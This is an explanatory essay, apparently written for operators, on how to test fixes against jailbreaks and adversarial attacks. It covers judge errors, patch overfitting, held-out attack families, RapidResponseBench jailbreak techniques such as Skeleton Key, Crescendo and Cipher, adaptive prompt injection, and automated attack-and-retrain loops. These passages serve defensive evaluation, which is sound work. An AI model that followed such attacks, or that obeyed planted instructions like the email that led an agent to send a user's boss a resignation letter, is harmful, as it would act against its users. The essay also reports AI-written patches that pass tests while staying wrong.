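Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much language models' answers to the same attack vary. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from each of 20 openly available models. A language model then scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful to the attacker). Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, including nearly one in five prompts whose scores ranged from 0 to 1.

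A gate that runs each attack once will miss some that still work. An attack that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 80% chance of failing in a single run, but only an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. Turning off the model's random choice of words doesn't fully solve this. Angell and colleagues note that versions of GPT-4 still gave varying answers with that setting.

The operator also has to decide how to combine the ten scores. Angell and colleagues use both the average, which estimates how often an attack works and how well, and the maximum, which shows the most harmful result an attacker got. The average suits attacks whose harm adds up, such as spam. When a single success does most of the damage, the maximum is more suitable.

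Repeating a prompt is no substitute for collecting more attacks. Leaving out corrections for small pools of examples, Qiu splits the variance of a score into three parts:

variance = *B* / *F* + *W* / (*F* × *m*) + *R* / (*F* × *m* × *r*).

*F* is the number of families, *m* the number of attacks in each, and *r* the number of runs of each attack. *B* is the variance between families, *W* the variance between attacks in the same family, and *R* the variance between runs of the same attack. More runs of each attack reduce only the uncertainty that comes from *R*. Twenty attacks run ten times each produce 200 answers, but if the results vary mainly between attacks, the operator learns little more than from running each attack once.

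The maximum also needs wider error bars than the usual correction provides. Qiu tested a similar measure, whether a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. With questions from 10 templates, intervals widened by the square root of the design effect contained the true score only 76% of the time, compared with at least 93% for the average success rate.

### Errors by automatic judges

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so operators usually have another language model judge them. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted an attack as successful because the model hadn't refused, even when its answer contained nothing harmful, which exaggerated the attacks' success. In a release gate, this error would also favour fixes that make the model refuse outright over fixes that let it give a safe and useful answer.

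The measured attack success rate depends on two properties of the judge:

measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

Suppose a fix lets through 2% of attacks, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 5% of harmless answers as successes. The measured success rate is then 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, so a fix that really stops 98% of attacks seems to stop only 93.3% and fails a 95% floor. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they can pass a fix that should fail. If the judge missed half of all successes and raised no false alarms, a fix that let through 8% of attacks would seem to let through only 4% and would pass the same floor.

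More test examples don't correct either error, but people can check part of the judge's work. If the fix works, the judge will mark few answers as successful attacks, so someone can read them all. In a run of 200 attempts, the judge in the first example would mark about 13. To find successful attacks the judge missed, reviewers need to read a random sample of the other answers. If they read 299 and find no successful attack, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the answers the judge passed were successful attacks.

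Faults in the scoring code need a different check. Huo and colleagues corrected a bug that had averaged meaningless zeros into a video model's scores. It never caused a crash, and they found it only by reading the code. They recommend recording the version of the test code with every result, so that nobody mistakes a change in the scoring for a change in the model.

### Using the same test set again

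When a candidate fails, the engineers change it and try again, often on the same test set. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten unrelated bad candidates passes is about 40%. The risk grows if the engineers use earlier scores to decide what to change, because they may fit the fix to the test set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then kept only the features that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from the 500 strongest of these scored over 63% on the test set. The score varied little when they repeated the experiment,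 so ordinary error bars would not have revealed the problem.

Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that engineers can query only through a program called Thresholdout. The program compares a candidate's training score with its test score. If the two scores are close, the engineers learn only that. Otherwise, they get the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

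In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result. But Dwork and colleagues treated scores within about four points of each other as close, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by that much, which is much too coarse for a final check against a one-point margin. A hotfix team could still use the method while developing candidates and keep a separate set for the final test.

Renggli and colleagues instead limit what developers learn from the test set and count how often it is used. They calculated how many labelled examples are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability.

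| Use of the test set | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| One model | about 46,000 |
| 32 models, results hidden from the developers | about 63,000 |
| 32 models, developers told "pass" or "fail" each time | about 157,000 |

The last figure is so high because 32 pass-or-fail results can form 2^32 different sequences, each of which might lead the developers to a different next model, and the guarantee has to cover them all. The required number of examples would be far higher if it grew faster than the logarithm of the number of sequences.

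These calculations make almost no assumptions about the models. Comparing a new model's accuracy with the old one's by the same basic method would take about 642,000 examples if developers saw all 32 results. If the two models disagree on at most 10% of inputs, a tighter formula reduces this to 67,000. If developers label only the inputs where the models disagree, they need about 2,200 labels for each new model, which Renggli and colleagues estimate would take three hours.

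Another of their options suits a hotfix especially well. Developers learn whether each candidate passed, but the operator replaces the test set as soon as one passes. Until then, every result has been "fail", so only one sequence of earlier results is possible at each step, and the test set can be as small as if the results were hidden. Developers can then use the old test set as development data.

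An operator with a small incident set can apply the same idea by deciding in advance how many candidates it will test and dividing the allowed 5% risk among them. With five candidates, each has to pass at 99% confidence. Stopping 20 of 20 attacks then shows only that a candidate stops at least 79% of such attacks, down from 86%, and the upper bound on the upload filter's fall in accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.73 points. This works only if the engineers are told nothing about a failed candidate except that it failed. If they see which attacks got through, they can train the next candidate on those attacks, and the operator needs new ones to test it.

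## Why does a patch that stops the observed attacks miss new ones?

Even a large incident set can't rule out patch overfitting, in which a fix stops the recorded attacks but not others that exploit the same weakness. This happens because a few hundred examples don't determine most of a model's behaviour, and training tends to produce the easiest rule that fits them.

### Many rules fit the same attacks

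Suppose a filter uses only ten yes-or-no features of each image, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. If the training images cover 700 of them, they determine the answer for those 700 but not for the other 324. A rule can give either answer for each of the 324, so 2^324 different rules (a number with 98 digits) classify every training image correctly. Only some of those rules would stop the next attack. A real filter uses many thousands of pixel values, so its training images determine a far smaller part of its behaviour.

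The rule the model learns depends on how training works. Suppose one of the image-sharing site's four attack families comes from a free online tool that lays a faint grid over a banned picture. The grid appears in all 50 recorded attacks from this family and in none of the ordinary training images. The filter also has a feature that responds to the banned content itself, but the attack weakens that response, so the feature is active in only 70% of these attacks. It is also active in 10% of ordinary images.

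In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average over all training images of

(correct label − predicted probability of an attack) × feature value,

where the label is 1 for an attack and 0 for an ordinary image. If half the training images are attacks and the classifier starts by giving every image a probability of 0.5, this average is 0.25 for the grid and 0.15 for the content. The grid's weight therefore grows faster. By the time the classifier gives attacks a probability of 0.99 and ordinary images 0.01, the average for the content has shrunk to 0.003, and training has almost stopped.

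The attacker then switches to a tool that adds wavy lines. Without the grid, the classifier cannot distinguish the new images from the 10% of ordinary images in which the content feature is active, and it has learned to let those through. If the training data had not contained the grid, the classifier would have had to rely on the content feature. It would then have caught about 70% of the attacks but also blocked more ordinary images.

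A guard for a language model can fail in the same way. If all the recorded jailbreaks come from one template that people shared online, the template's opening phrase perfectly separates them from ordinary requests. An attacker can then get past a guard that relies on that phrase just by rewriting the opening.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training might seem safe from this problem because its attacks keep changing with the model. But if a single method makes all of them, they can still share a pattern. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cheap attack that changes each pixel once:

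δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image).

Here ε is the most the attacker may change a pixel, usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR10 classifiers with several versions of FGSM. They then attacked each classifier with PGD, taking 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

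| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, starting from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

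Two of the models resisted the FGSM attack they had trained on but had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. When it happens, a fairly robust model loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data).

Wong and colleagues suggest that the training attacks lacked variety. Starting from the original image, FGSM moves a pixel by exactly 8 in one direction or the other, or leaves it alone, so the model learns to resist only those values. When they ran PGD on a failed model, the changes PGD found tended to fall between those values. A random start fills in the missing values. A step of 16 undoes this because it pushes every pixel to the limit, wherever the pixel started. They conclude that training attacks can be weak as long as they cover the whole range of changes an attacker could make.

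The model with a step of 16 also had the highest clean accuracy in the table. An operator whose incident set contained only FGSM attacks would probably have chosen it.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a collapse more closely by saving the model every 100 training batches. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Before the collapse, FGSM and PGD pushed the images in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction). Afterwards, the similarity was zero. The training attack no longer did any damage, so the model was in effect training on ordinary images, which would explain the gain in clean accuracy.

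A weak test would have missed the collapse, because the model's accuracy under a PGD attack with only three steps rose to 86%. The training loss also gave little sign of it. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness.

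Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far. On CIFAR10, half the runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. But the reset works only with a training method designed to keep the average robust, and it fails with plain FGSM training. Detecting the drop also requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, which an operator may not have after a real incident.

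*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same problem with a single-step attack other than FGSM, and describes it as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the problem with backdoors, in which a model learns to react to a planted mark in its input, similar to what happened with the grid.

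### Robust overfitting

Training on a stronger attack avoids the sudden collapse, but accuracy under attack can still decline gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers against PGD and tested them with the same attack on new images. Accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising, but accuracy on the attacked new images peaked and then fell, which they call robust overfitting.

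| Dataset | Under attack, at the peak | Under attack, at the end | Clean, at the peak | Clean, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy was slightly higher at the end than at the peak, so choosing between the two versions by clean accuracy would have favored the less robust one. A stronger attack can reveal catastrophic overfitting even on the training images, but robust overfitting shows up only on images the model hasn't trained on, because the attack is the same one used in training.

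*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both problems to the loss of features shared by several classes, such as wheels for cars and lorries. After catastrophic overfitting, the model had almost completely lost these features.

Rice and colleagues found that stopping training early was the best single remedy. They set aside 1,000 training images, tested each version of a smaller CIFAR10 model on them under attack, and kept the best. That version scored 53.1% on the test images under attack, compared with 53.3% for the best version they could have picked. Standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights or blanking out parts of the training images, did no better.

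TRADES had seemed a large advance, but Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training did slightly better if they stopped it at the right moment. For a hotfix, the danger is that engineers keep fine-tuning until the model gets every incident input right, even though an earlier version that still got a few wrong may stop more new attacks.

More varied data has helped. Rice and colleagues reached 59.8% by combining early stopping with extra images that an ordinary classifier labelled. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models (a type of image generator) and from using those models' internal representations to guide training. The method still relies on adversarial training.

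### Attacks of a different type

A model can generalise well to new images and still fail when the attacker changes technique. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. To measure the problem, the researchers trained 48 models against eight attacks, using 100 ImageNet classes and CIFAR10.

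The most common training attack, L∞, limits how far each pixel may move. As unforeseen attacks, they used simulated snow, simulated fog, striped noise, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, and L1, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. They tested each attack at six strengths and computed

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

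A score near 100 means that the model resists the attack about as well as one trained specifically against it.

| Pixel limit in L∞ training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

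Training against L∞ attacks with a limit of up to 4 also helped a lot against the other attacks. As the limit rose from 8 to 32, the score against L∞ rose by 5.5 points while the average score against the others fell by more than 10. An operator who tested only the attack used in training would have concluded that the models trained with the highest limits were among the best.

Adding a second, related attack to the training helped very little against unforeseen attacks. Training against L2, which limits the overall size of the change, gave an average of 50.7 on those attacks, while training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and gave 50.9. In the FGSM experiments, by contrast, covering the full range of one attack made a large difference.

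AugMix gave some protection without using any attacks in training. It trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, and it raised a standard classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on ordinary images from 94.2% to 95.1%. The average was still far below what adversarial training achieved.

A weak test attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. One model trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist warping well when the distortions were small, but failed when they were larger.

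These models are old, and newer work tests a wider range. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 kinds of alteration on six datasets to compare design choices such as architecture and pre-training. It warns that artificial alterations are an imperfect guide to real conditions. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead updates the model over time to keep it robust as attackers adapt, which is closer to how an operator issues hotfixes.

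### Plausible patches in ordinary software

Software engineers have a similar problem with automated program repair, in which a tool writes a patch and a test suite checks it. They call a patch plausible if it passes every test, and correct only if it also does what the developers intended. A patch that passes the tests but is still wrong is called an "overfitting patch". *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the idea of plausible patches to Qi and colleagues (2015) and the term "overfitting patch" to Smith and colleagues (2015).

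*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines how common such patches are on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests on accepted patches from three AI tools, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then had a language model write new tests designed to behave differently on the tool's patch and the developers' patch. The tests exposed a difference in 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were incorrect, which had raised the tools' reported success rates by about six percentage points.

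One of their examples comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A program crashed when it created a point with ordinary coordinates while automatic evaluation was off, because a check wrongly reported that the coordinates were imaginary. The developers corrected the check, while the tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. That stopped the crash but also let the program create points with imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because none of the tests tried to create such a point.

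Adding tests helps only if they check the right things. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 patches written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of automatically generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the developers' own tests. With GPT-4o, the failure rate was 33.0%.

Tests can also be too specific. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' solution, so they could reject other valid fixes. Similarly, an incident set that requires one exact refusal message would reject a hotfix that gave a safe and helpful answer.

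Research on repairing models has a related weakness. You et al. note that some published methods use part of the test set to make the repair. Those methods' scores therefore can't show whether the repair works on anything new.

### An attacker looks for the gap

The comparison with software holds because a program or a model can give the right answer on every tested input and do anything on the rest. But people run into most software bugs by accident, while an attacker searches for inputs that the model still gets wrong.

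Suppose a patch fails on one input in 1,000. If ordinary users encounter those inputs at random, they will see a failure 0.1% of the time. An attacker can keep trying variants until one works, then reuse it until the operator fixes the flaw.

Attackers can also use the model's responses to guide their search. Kang and colleagues compared randomly placed snow with snow whose intensity and direction the attack had optimised against the classifier. Random snow had little effect even when it was heavy, but the optimised snow caused confident mistakes although it was lighter. A patch could therefore pass thousands of random tests and still fail against a guided search.

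The operator of a model also lacks two things that help software engineers find bad patches. Wang and colleagues could compare each patch with one the developers had written, but an operator in the middle of an incident has no correct fix to compare with. A reviewer can also read the SymPy patch and see that it skips a check. An operator usually can't tell from a retrained filter's weights that it relies on a grid, and has to find out by attacking the filter.

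## How can a gate test a patch against attacks nobody has seen yet?

Engineers can estimate how well a patch will stop future attacks by testing it on attacks that weren't used in training it. The four ways to do this differ in how similar the test attacks are to the training attacks.

| Test | Attacks used in the test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Recorded attacks that the engineers set aside at random | The patch didn't just memorise its training examples |
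| Generated variants | New versions of recorded attacks, usually written by a language model | The patch stops the same techniques when the wording or target changes |
| Family left out | Every recorded attack from one family | The training method can produce a patch that stops a technique missing from its training data |
| Fresh attacks | Attacks that people or programs develop against the patched system | These attackers couldn't get past the patch with the time and access they had |

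### Setting attacks aside at random

Suppose the image-sharing site's engineers shuffle its 200 recorded attack images into five groups of 40. They train the filter on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. Over the five rounds, the filter catches 190 of the 200 images, or 95%, and in each round it is tested only on images left out of its training.

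A filter that only stored fingerprints of its training images would have caught none of the test images, so this result rules that out. But shuffling puts about ten images from each of the four families in every test group and leaves about 40 from each in training. The filter can therefore pass by recognising the marks each attack tool leaves, such as the faint grid. The 95% is a fair estimate of how well the filter would do if attackers kept using the same four techniques.

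Near-duplicates can make the test even easier. If an attacker uploads one picture ten times with tiny changes, a random split will probably put some copies in training and others in the test. The engineers should keep such copies together when they split the data. They can also split by date, training on the earlier attacks and testing on the later ones, which is a little closer to what the patch will face.

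### Generated variants

Just after an incident, an operator may have only a few examples of the attack, but a language model can write variants of them. Peng and colleagues built the RapidResponseBench benchmark to measure how well quick fixes work when trained on these variants.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote each variant from one recorded jailbreak and a different harmful goal. It first summarised the technique, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new goal. It made 1,000 attempts for each technique.

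Some attempts to write variants failed. In one, a request for weapon-building instructions became a request for a household device that warns neighbours of an emergency. If engineers label that prompt as an attack, they train the guard to block a harmless request or, in a test set, count a correct answer as a mistake. An operator can remove most of these failures by running each variant on the baseline and keeping only those that produce a harmful answer. The test should also have its own variants, preferably written by a different model and based on recorded attacks that the engineers didn't use in training.

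RapidResponseBench covers six jailbreak techniques, each with an altered version that appears only in the test.

| Technique | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewording the request | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a task such as completing a table or a program | The task is to complete a paragraph |
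| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds a second instruction |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Contains more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves towards the request over several messages | The user's messages are in code |
| Cipher | The request is in a Caesar cipher or number code | The request is in Morse code |

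The researchers built three sets of attacks: one to supply the recorded examples, one to test new attacks of the same kind, and one to test altered attacks. Each set used 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each behind the guard classifier Llama-Guard-2, which read the requests but not the answers. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked.

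They compared five fixes:

- Guard fine-tuning: train the guard classifier on the attacks and on harmless requests.
- Text patterns: have a language model write filter rules that match the attacks.
- Embedding: convert each prompt to a list of numbers and train a simple classifier on the lists.
- Guard few-shot: show the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
- Defence prompt: add a short reminder, written by a language model, to the end of the user's prompt.

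Guard fine-tuning worked best. With a single recorded example of each technique, it cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, averaged over the three models. These reductions are relative, so if half of each kind of attack had worked before the fix, about 0.2% of the new attacks and 3.2% of the altered ones would still work. An operator whose gate sets an absolute threshold therefore needs the remaining success rate as well as the percentage reduction.

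The researchers trained the guard for one pass on about 6,000 recorded and generated jailbreaks (5,000 for GPT-4o, which had resisted every many-shot attack) and as many harmless WildChat requests. They then reset the guard's threshold to match the system's old refusal rate. All five fixes still increased refusals on the WildChat test queries, and guard fine-tuning increased them least.

Text patterns did almost as well on unaltered attacks, cutting the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold after one example of each technique, but did much worse on altered ones. For each attack, a language model had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched it without matching known harmless prompts. The model could do that simply by picking a phrase from the attack's template, such as one about completing a table, but the pattern would then miss a version that asks for a paragraph. An operator that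 tested only unaltered attacks could easily have chosen the patterns, which are quicker to release than a retrained guard.

The number of generated variants also made a large difference. When guard fine-tuning used one recorded example of each technique and no variants, the attack success rate averaged 12% across unaltered and altered attacks. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants of each technique, it fell to about 1.3%. Variants roughly halved the rate for text patterns and for the embedding classifier, but hardly helped the defence prompt, which had done better than both guard fine-tuning and text patterns without variants. An operator that compares fixes before generating variants could therefore pick the wrong one.

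Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. With guard fine-tuning, going from the weakest model to the strongest (they ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters) cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though not every step up brought an improvement. The other fixes gained little from stronger models.

The main limit of these results is that every altered attack used a technique the guard had already been retrained on, so the 93.6% reduction does not estimate how well the guard would stop a seventh technique. To measure that, the researchers would have to train on five techniques and attack with the sixth. They also did not adjust the alterations to what the retrained guard blocked. They warn that attackers who learn how an operator makes its fixes may find ways around those fixes.

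According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic trains guard classifiers on generated variants of newly discovered jailbreaks as part of its rapid response methods. It aims to strengthen its guards within days to weeks. The report cites Peng and colleagues' results as an important reason to think this is feasible, but acknowledges that the method helps less with attacks unlike the recorded ones. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to find jailbreaks, and plans to use their reports to test how well it can patch new ones.

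### Leaving out a whole family

The image-sharing site can run the test that RapidResponseBench lacks. Its engineers train the filter on three attack families, test it on the fourth, and repeat until they have left out each family once. The invented results below compare this test with the random split.

| Family | Caught with a random split | Caught with the family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Faint grid | 48 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
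| Banned picture inside a larger one | 47 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Shifted colours | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Blurring | 49 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Total | 190 of 200 (95%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

Both tests used the same images and training method. In the random split, the filter could learn each family's marks from other images in that family. Without those images, it had to rely on what the families had in common, which was enough for most of the blurred pictures but few of those with a grid.

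A hotfix that scores 45% may still be worth releasing. If attackers moved to new techniques and the filter stopped 45 of their 100 daily attacks, the 4,000 extra errors a day would be about 89 per attack stopped, compared with 42 if it stopped 95. A site that considers one attack as harmful as 100 ordinary errors should still release the hotfix. If the site considers an attack only as harmful as 60 errors, it should release the hotfix only if it expects most attackers to keep using the old techniques.

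The 45% is also a rough estimate, because four families are a very small sample. It measures the training method rather than the filter the site will release, which the engineers will train on all four families. They should report the lowest score along with the average, because attackers who can choose between new techniques will choose the ones that work.

The result also depends on how the engineers sort the attacks. If two tools add the same grid but the engineers count them as separate families, leaving one family out of training still leaves the grid in. For jailbreaks, the classification used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) can help. It divides single-message jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 mechanisms by how they get past a model's safeguards, and assigns each attack to the one mechanism that best describes it. An operator could leave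 out a whole category at a time, which is a harder test than leaving out a single mechanism.

### Why a fixed test set overestimates robustness

All three tests so far use attacks that someone chose before the patch was finished. They usually make a patch look more robust than it is, because they report an average over the chosen attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. For any harmful goal,

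average success over the fixed attacks ≤ success of the best fixed attack ≤ success of the best possible attack.

Suppose engineers test a guard with five techniques on 100 harmful goals, and each technique succeeds on four goals that the others miss. The average success rate is 4%, but an attacker who tried all five techniques would achieve 20 of the 100 goals. One who could also invent new techniques would achieve at least those 20, and perhaps many more. Apart from chance variation, the fixed test therefore gives an upper estimate of the guard's robustness.

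The MLCommons benchmark, released in October 2026 by an industry group that runs shared tests of AI systems, has the same limit because it uses known kinds of attack and doesn't adapt them to the system under test. Maple and colleagues gave eight openly available models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Under role-play and template attacks it was 35.7%, so an attacker who used only those would have succeeded nearly twice as often as the average. Encodings and small changes to the text were much less effective, at 12.0% to 14.9%.

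The benchmark's attacks were not tuned to most of the models either. The researchers tuned each attack's settings on three models, then used the same settings on all eight. They note that attacks optimised for one model don't always work well on others. One version of Qwen2.5-7B was in both groups, and they warn that it may therefore look less robust than it should. A hotfix tested only on recorded attacks looks more robust than it should, because the attackers developed those attacks against the baseline.

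MLCommons keeps its exact attacks secret so that developers can't train on them, and an operator can likewise hide its test attacks from the engineers who build the patch.

The benchmark's absolute figures are uncertain because its automated judge made many mistakes. On a sample labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It can't have wrongly flagged safe answers that often across the whole benchmark, because it would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one was safe, and it flagged fewer. The labelled sample was probably harder to judge than the full set, so its error rates can't be used to correct the overall results.

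Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain this. The models may not have understood the disguised requests, or the judge may not have understood the answers. The models may also have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained.

An operator can check whether a hotfix is reacting to an attack's format rather than to the harmful request by testing it on harmless prompts in the same format. If the hotfix blocks those too, it may miss the same harmful request in another format. Blocking a format that ordinary users never need may be acceptable as a stopgap, but the operator shouldn't mistake it for protection against the request itself.

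### Fresh attacks on the patched system

The hardest test is an adaptive attack, in which people or programs attack the candidate, see what it blocks, and adjust their next attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated 12 recently published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AI agents, which read emails or web pages and act for a user. For each of seven defences, they recorded the highest success rate among fixed attacks and among adaptive ones. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

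The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which take much more computation, on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable. Some of the gap between the two results may come from that selection. Even so, some defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, which is too many to trust a gate that uses only fixed attacks.

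He and colleagues also measured whether the agent finished the user's task while under attack. A hotfix that makes an agent stop whenever it reads something suspicious would have a very low attack success rate, but anyone could then disable the agent by sending it a suspicious email. The gate should count an attack as handled only if the agent ignores the injected instruction and still does what the user asked.

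An adaptive test can also overestimate a defence's robustness if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection and an attempt to test that defence with a program that learns from its successful attacks. The program received no signal it could use to improve its attacks. The researchers concluded that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

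An operator responding to an incident can easily check for this problem because it already knows that the baseline is vulnerable. It can first run the attacker on the baseline with the same number of attempts. If the attacker can't break the baseline, its failure to break the hotfix is little evidence that the hotfix works. If it can, the operator can compare how many attempts each system takes to break. For example, an attacker might typically need 10 attempts to break the baseline and 400 to break the hotfix. The hotfix would still be vulnerable, but the attack would take 40 times as many attempts, giving the operator's monitoring more chances to notice it.

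Human testers may try attacks that a program would not, but they have to test the version the operator plans to release. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a prototype of the guards withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. A later version refused far fewer and was similarly robust on synthetic tests. Those tests are weaker evidence than human attacks, so the prototype's results shouldn't count as a passed human test for the later version.

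Human testers can also use programs to improve attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic is using the result to improve its safeguards. A recorded attack that a hotfix blocks may need only a few changes to work again, so testers should try to repair blocked attacks as well as look for new ones.

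### Attack-and-retrain loops

Some companies now run automated attackers continuously and train their models on the attacks they find. OpenAI used this method to produce the fix it released for its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. It trained a language model to write prompt injections and rewarded it when they worked. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can try it in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives the company's own attacker an advantage.

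According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used the attacks to train the new version of the agent and to identify improvements to its monitoring and the agent's instructions. But the company published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be completely solved.

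Google DeepMind has a similar programme for its Gemini models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe tests with prompt injections that try to make the assistant send out private information. A real attacker wouldn't know what that information was or exactly what the user had asked. The automated attackers therefore tune each instruction on many invented conversations, minimising

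(conversations in which the attack fails) / (all conversations used for tuning).

The researchers then measure success on conversations the attackers didn't use for tuning. Otherwise, an instruction that works only in the conversation it was written for would make the model look more vulnerable than it is.

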